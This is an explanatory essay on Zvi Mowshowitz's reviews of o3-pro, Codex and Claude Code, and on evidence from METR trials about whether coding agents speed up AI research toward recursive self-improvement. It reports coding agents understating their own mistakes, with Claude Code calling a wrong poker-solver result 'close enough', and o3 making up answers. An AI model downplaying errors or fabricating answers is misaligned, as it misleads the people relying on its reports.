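Mowshowitz often called o3 a "lying liar", so a trustworthy model that was nearly as clever would have been worth a long wait. The economist Tyler Cowen said that o3-pro hallucinated far less than other models and could solve economics problems that o3 couldn't. But the writer Erik Hoel, after using it for the first time, reported many mistakes, massive overconfidence, and trouble with citations and dates. Mowshowitz's readers were also divided, and his poll of 19 split evenly.

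Mowshowitz guessed that o3-pro hallucinated modestly less, despite its nearly flat score on the Confabulations benchmark, for three reasons. He thought it was more likely to know or find the right answer. It also considered the whole answer for longer, so it was less likely than o3 to start writing and then produce something just to complete the answer. Finally, people who expect to wait 20 minutes write better questions and are less likely to ask for something that would lead the model to make things up.

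The first reason alone could make a large difference. For example, if o3 answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly and made up answers to half of the other 30, it would give 15 false answers. If o3-pro answered 85 correctly and made up answers to half of the other 15, it would give seven or eight. Users would see about half as many falsehoods, but a test of unanswerable questions would show no change. If the third reason, which is about the users, explains most of the difference, people could get the same benefit from o3 by asking it better questions.

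Cowen and Hoel may also have been asking for different things. Another user, Xeophon, found o3-pro good at following one problem in depth but said it hallucinated badly when asked for a broad overview of a topic or a set of papers. Solving an economics problem is the first kind of task, while Hoel's complaints about citations and dates seem to fit the second better. But neither Cowen nor Hoel gave counts, and Hoel based his verdict on a single session.

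Mowshowitz thought it would be definitive if there were questions that o3-pro got right and o3 got wrong, and none the other way round. That is too strong, because the models' answers vary between attempts and o3 might have succeeded on a second try. Emad, another user, preferred 20 attempts with o3 to one with o3-pro for all but some very advanced problems. Nobody in the review had run a fair test, which would give both models the same questions several times and have the answers checked by someone who didn't know which model had written them.

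### Codex and Claude Code in 2026

By January 2026 Mowshowitz was coding regularly and preferred Claude Code, which he called "for now, special" when used with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model. He wrote that almost none of the excitement about coding agents was about Codex or Jules, Google's agent. In May 2025 he had thought it quite plausible that Jules would turn out better than Codex.

This time he drew on his own experience building a browser extension to help format and publish his newsletter. He had got stuck when using Cursor and then Google's Antigravity. With Claude Code, new features usually worked on the first or second try, and he estimated that the extension saved him about 10 minutes a day. He also let Claude Code run in the background while he did other things, checking when it needed prompting, which is how OpenAI had wanted people to use Codex. He tried to have it rebuild an old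 sports-betting system of his, but too many details went wrong, and he gave up on doing that without close supervision.

That month he also reprinted the kind of comparison that was missing in 2025. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had written poker programs for his PhD, built the same poker solver with Codex and with Claude Code. Both agents made mistakes and understated them. Claude Code's version calculated that a player with $100 in the pot who always folds loses $93, and Brown got the reply that this was close enough to $100. Neither agent managed to build the graphical interface Brown wanted. When he asked for faster versions, Codex's ran six times as fast as Claude Code's. One project by an OpenAI employee can't settle which agent is better, but it shows that the better agent could differ from one part of a job to the next.

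Mowshowitz rated the two agents more evenly after both companies released new models. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, he judged Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex competitive with Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and told serious users to try both. Every's staff had mostly switched to Claude Code by January, but were divided again in Every's *GPT-5.3 Codex vs. Opus 4.6*. Shipper used the two about equally, Opus for loose experiments and Codex for serious engineering. Klaassen, by now a Claude Code devotee, mainly used Opus but went to Codex for planning and review, and a third colleague mainly used Codex. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, Mowshowitz similarly suggested that programmers consider giving their problems to both OpenAI's next model and Opus 4.6.

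In the spring, Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8* that three faults had made Claude Code worse for parts of March and April, and that an upgrade had let Codex operate programs on a Mac without interrupting the person using it. When an OpenAI employee said that Codex would keep improving rapidly, he answered "We'll see if they can keep up with Claude Code", which suggests that he still thought Claude Code was ahead.

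Mowshowitz's newest posts compare models, and OpenAI has had no separate line of coding models since GPT-5.4. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (16 November 2026), he used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most things and its larger Fable 5.2 for difficult, long or complex tasks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (27 November 2026), he described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent and very unwise. It could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, and most of the feedback he had seen was negative. He still found it highly useful for people who could set up a task so that it needed no wisdom, much as sdmat had said of Codex 18 months before.

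## Whether coding agents were speeding up AI development

AI companies employ a lot of programmers, so a tool that makes programmers faster could help them build the next model sooner, and that model could then power a better tool. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz's Codex review focuses on how useful the agent was to programmers and makes no sustained argument about AI research. His views on the loop appear in other posts from the same weeks, mainly his reply to an essay by Sam Altman.

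### The reply to Altman

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that scientists were already reporting being two or three times as productive as before. He said existing tools would now help people find new scientific insights and build better AI systems. He granted that this was different from an AI rewriting its own code with no human involved, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described two other feedback loops, in which income from AI pays for data centers that run more AI, and robots might one day build other robots and the factories that make their chips.

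In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz answered this passage with "Yep" but gave no figures for any speedup. He summed up Altman's timeline as "AI 2028", a play on *AI 2027*, a scenario from that April in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The 2028 date is Mowshowitz's reading. Altman had written that systems able to produce novel insights would likely arrive in 2026 and that robots doing real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, but he gave no year for a completed loop.

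Altman expected people to adapt to AI and find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replied that earlier inventions were tools that left humans as the most capable agents, while Altman was describing machines that would do the new jobs better too. He compared this to chess, where computers began beating people, then for a short time a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, and then the person had nothing to add. If the comparison holds, a programmer directing Codex in 2025 was in the middle stage.

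Altman's plan was to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems act toward what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile these goals, because he didn't see how individual users would get the freedom Altman promised them if every AI served the collective. He also complained that Altman hadn't said how to solve alignment. Both objections apply whether the loop is fast or slow, but its speed affects how long people have to answer them.

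The economist Robin Hanson questioned the productivity figure. If scientists were two or three times as productive, he asked, wouldn't supply and demand have raised their wages by as much? Mowshowitz put the question to o3-pro, joking that his own economics had just become several times more productive, and gave what reads like his own one-sentence summary of its answer. According to that summary, contracts fix pay in advance, institutions cap it, and employers keep part of any gain. More output from everyone can lower its price, measured output may differ from what an employer can sell, and people may spend the saved time on something else. A scientist might therefore get a 10% raise and get it years late.

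The answer addresses Hanson's objection, because flat wages don't disprove a large gain. But the same list could also explain flat wages if there had been no gain, so wages can't support Altman's figure either. The remaining evidence for it is the scientists' own impressions, and a month later a randomized trial showed that such impressions can be very wrong.

### How an agent might raise a team's output

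Mowshowitz's weekly posts give several reasons to expect a speedup and some to discount it. One reason to expect it is that an engineer can direct several copies of Claude at once, much as Codex users could run tasks in parallel. Output is then limited by how well the engineer can switch between them. If an agent works for 30 minutes on each task and the engineer needs 15 minutes to write the request and check the result, three agents fill the engineer's time and finish four tasks an hour. A fourth agent would add nothing. If the engineer also needs five minutes to remember what each task was about, the rate drops to three an hour. Once the engineer's time is full, reducing the checking each task needs raises output, but making the agents faster does not.

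The backlog of easy jobs that Mowshowitz mentioned also makes some of the early gain temporary. For example, if a team normally finishes the ten small jobs that come in each week and has 200 more waiting, an agent that can do 30 a week would triple the team's output for ten weeks. Output would then return to ten jobs a week because the backlog would be gone.

A third argument, on the opposite side, is that speeding up a fixed chore can raise output by a larger percentage than the share of time it saves. If 20 hours of a 40-hour week go on overhead, such as repairing a broken setup or filling in forms, halving that overhead saves a quarter of the week but raises productive time by 50%, from 20 hours to 30. Any overhead the agent creates reduces the gain, so five extra hours spent reviewing its code would cut it to 25%.

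The same arithmetic is less encouraging for AI research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week and the rest of the work on each project takes as long as before, even instant coding can only double the output. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips, and writing code faster doesn't shorten that wait.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025, so it covers the tools people were using when Codex came out. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years.

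Each developer listed real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the time developers spent on the code, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

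The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Mowshowitz praised METR for running a proper trial and publishing a counterintuitive result that AI skeptics were bound to misuse. His best guess was that the result came partly from testing AI on mature projects that the developers knew intimately. He considered this close to a worst case for AI, because the work has to fit many local requirements that only the programmer knows. He also thought the developers mostly lacked experience with similar tools. The paper gives this second explanation some support, since only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots or other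 language models and METR gave everyone basic training.

METR's developers were in a position quite like that of engineers at an AI company who maintain the code that trains a large model, but not like that of a researcher writing a short, temporary program to test an idea. We can also learn little about Codex from the trial, since most of the developers worked alongside the AI in an editor and didn't leave it to run in the background. I don't think anyone can estimate the effect on AI research as a whole from the 19% slowdown in this setting, and Becker and colleagues were careful not to try.

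The trial's most useful finding for the argument between Altman and Hanson is that developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points. Scientists who say that AI has doubled their output may be right, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

METR started a second round in August 2025 with newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex, and lower pay of $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the results in February.

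| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR still thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were dropping out of the study. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

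Asynchronous work also made task times less reliable, because developers who started an agent and then worked on something else found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. OpenAI wanted people to use Codex this way, so a trial of this design would measure that way of working less well as it became more common.

### Code written and research done

In December 2025 OpenAI told Ars Technica that Codex had written most of its own code. That is a striking change from the research preview seven months earlier, but it doesn't show that development sped up. A team could have an agent write nearly everything and still ship no faster if people spent all the time they saved reviewing the code. Much of the code in a product like Codex, such as its interface, also does nothing to make the next model smarter.

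Anthropic has published a figure for the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what that meant for research. In the simplest of Kwa's models, a researcher's output rises by

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code.

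Kwa's answer barely changed when coding and other research work were assumed to be somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 on the assumption that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for wordier code lowers it more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very rough. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold, and researcher output is only about twice what it was. People also have agents write things they would never have bothered to write themselves, such as a web page for watching other agents run.

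Kwa settled on about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

If researchers get 2.5 times as much done, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress rises with researcher output to the power of 0.55, so 2.5 times the output gives about 1.7 times the pace. Eight times the code might therefore mean less than twice the progress, and a company could truthfully report either number.

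### Mowshowitz's view in 2026

By February 2026, Mowshowitz was endorsing the policy writer Dean Ball's statement that recursive self-improvement "is here and it is happening". He had also become more critical of Altman, calling the gentle singularity "pure unadulterated copium" and accusing Altman of knowing it was wrong. Yet the same weekly roundup included a prediction from Jimmy Ba, a departing co-founder of xAI, that self-improvement loops would go live within the next 12 months. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different things. Engineers were certainly using AI to build AI by then, as they had been when Altman called the loop larval, but AI that could run the research without them was still a forecast.

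The best evidence on the pace of research came that November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public measurement is a combined score from many benchmarks. That score had climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

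METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI then accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which is close to what Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's rule would give. The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because all the inputs are so uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Mowshowitz wrote "Yep" in June 2025, during the slower period that METR used as its baseline. METR's assessment therefore shows no sign that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up by then. It doesn't rule out that AI was already helping, because the baseline would include any help that was steady throughout that period. Altman's word "larval" is compatible with such help, but his figure of two or three times is a much bigger claim.

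Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said he was surprised not by the doubling but by how many others were surprised. Greenblatt, for one, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. He also noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this part of the case largely on trust.

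Two weeks later METR published its tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the original chart, that length had doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

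The models were weaker at work that required judgment. Newsroom America describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, which is the job of METR's own researchers. METR staff considered none of the designs useful. If choosing what to study stays this hard for models, human researchers will remain a bottleneck however quickly agents write code.
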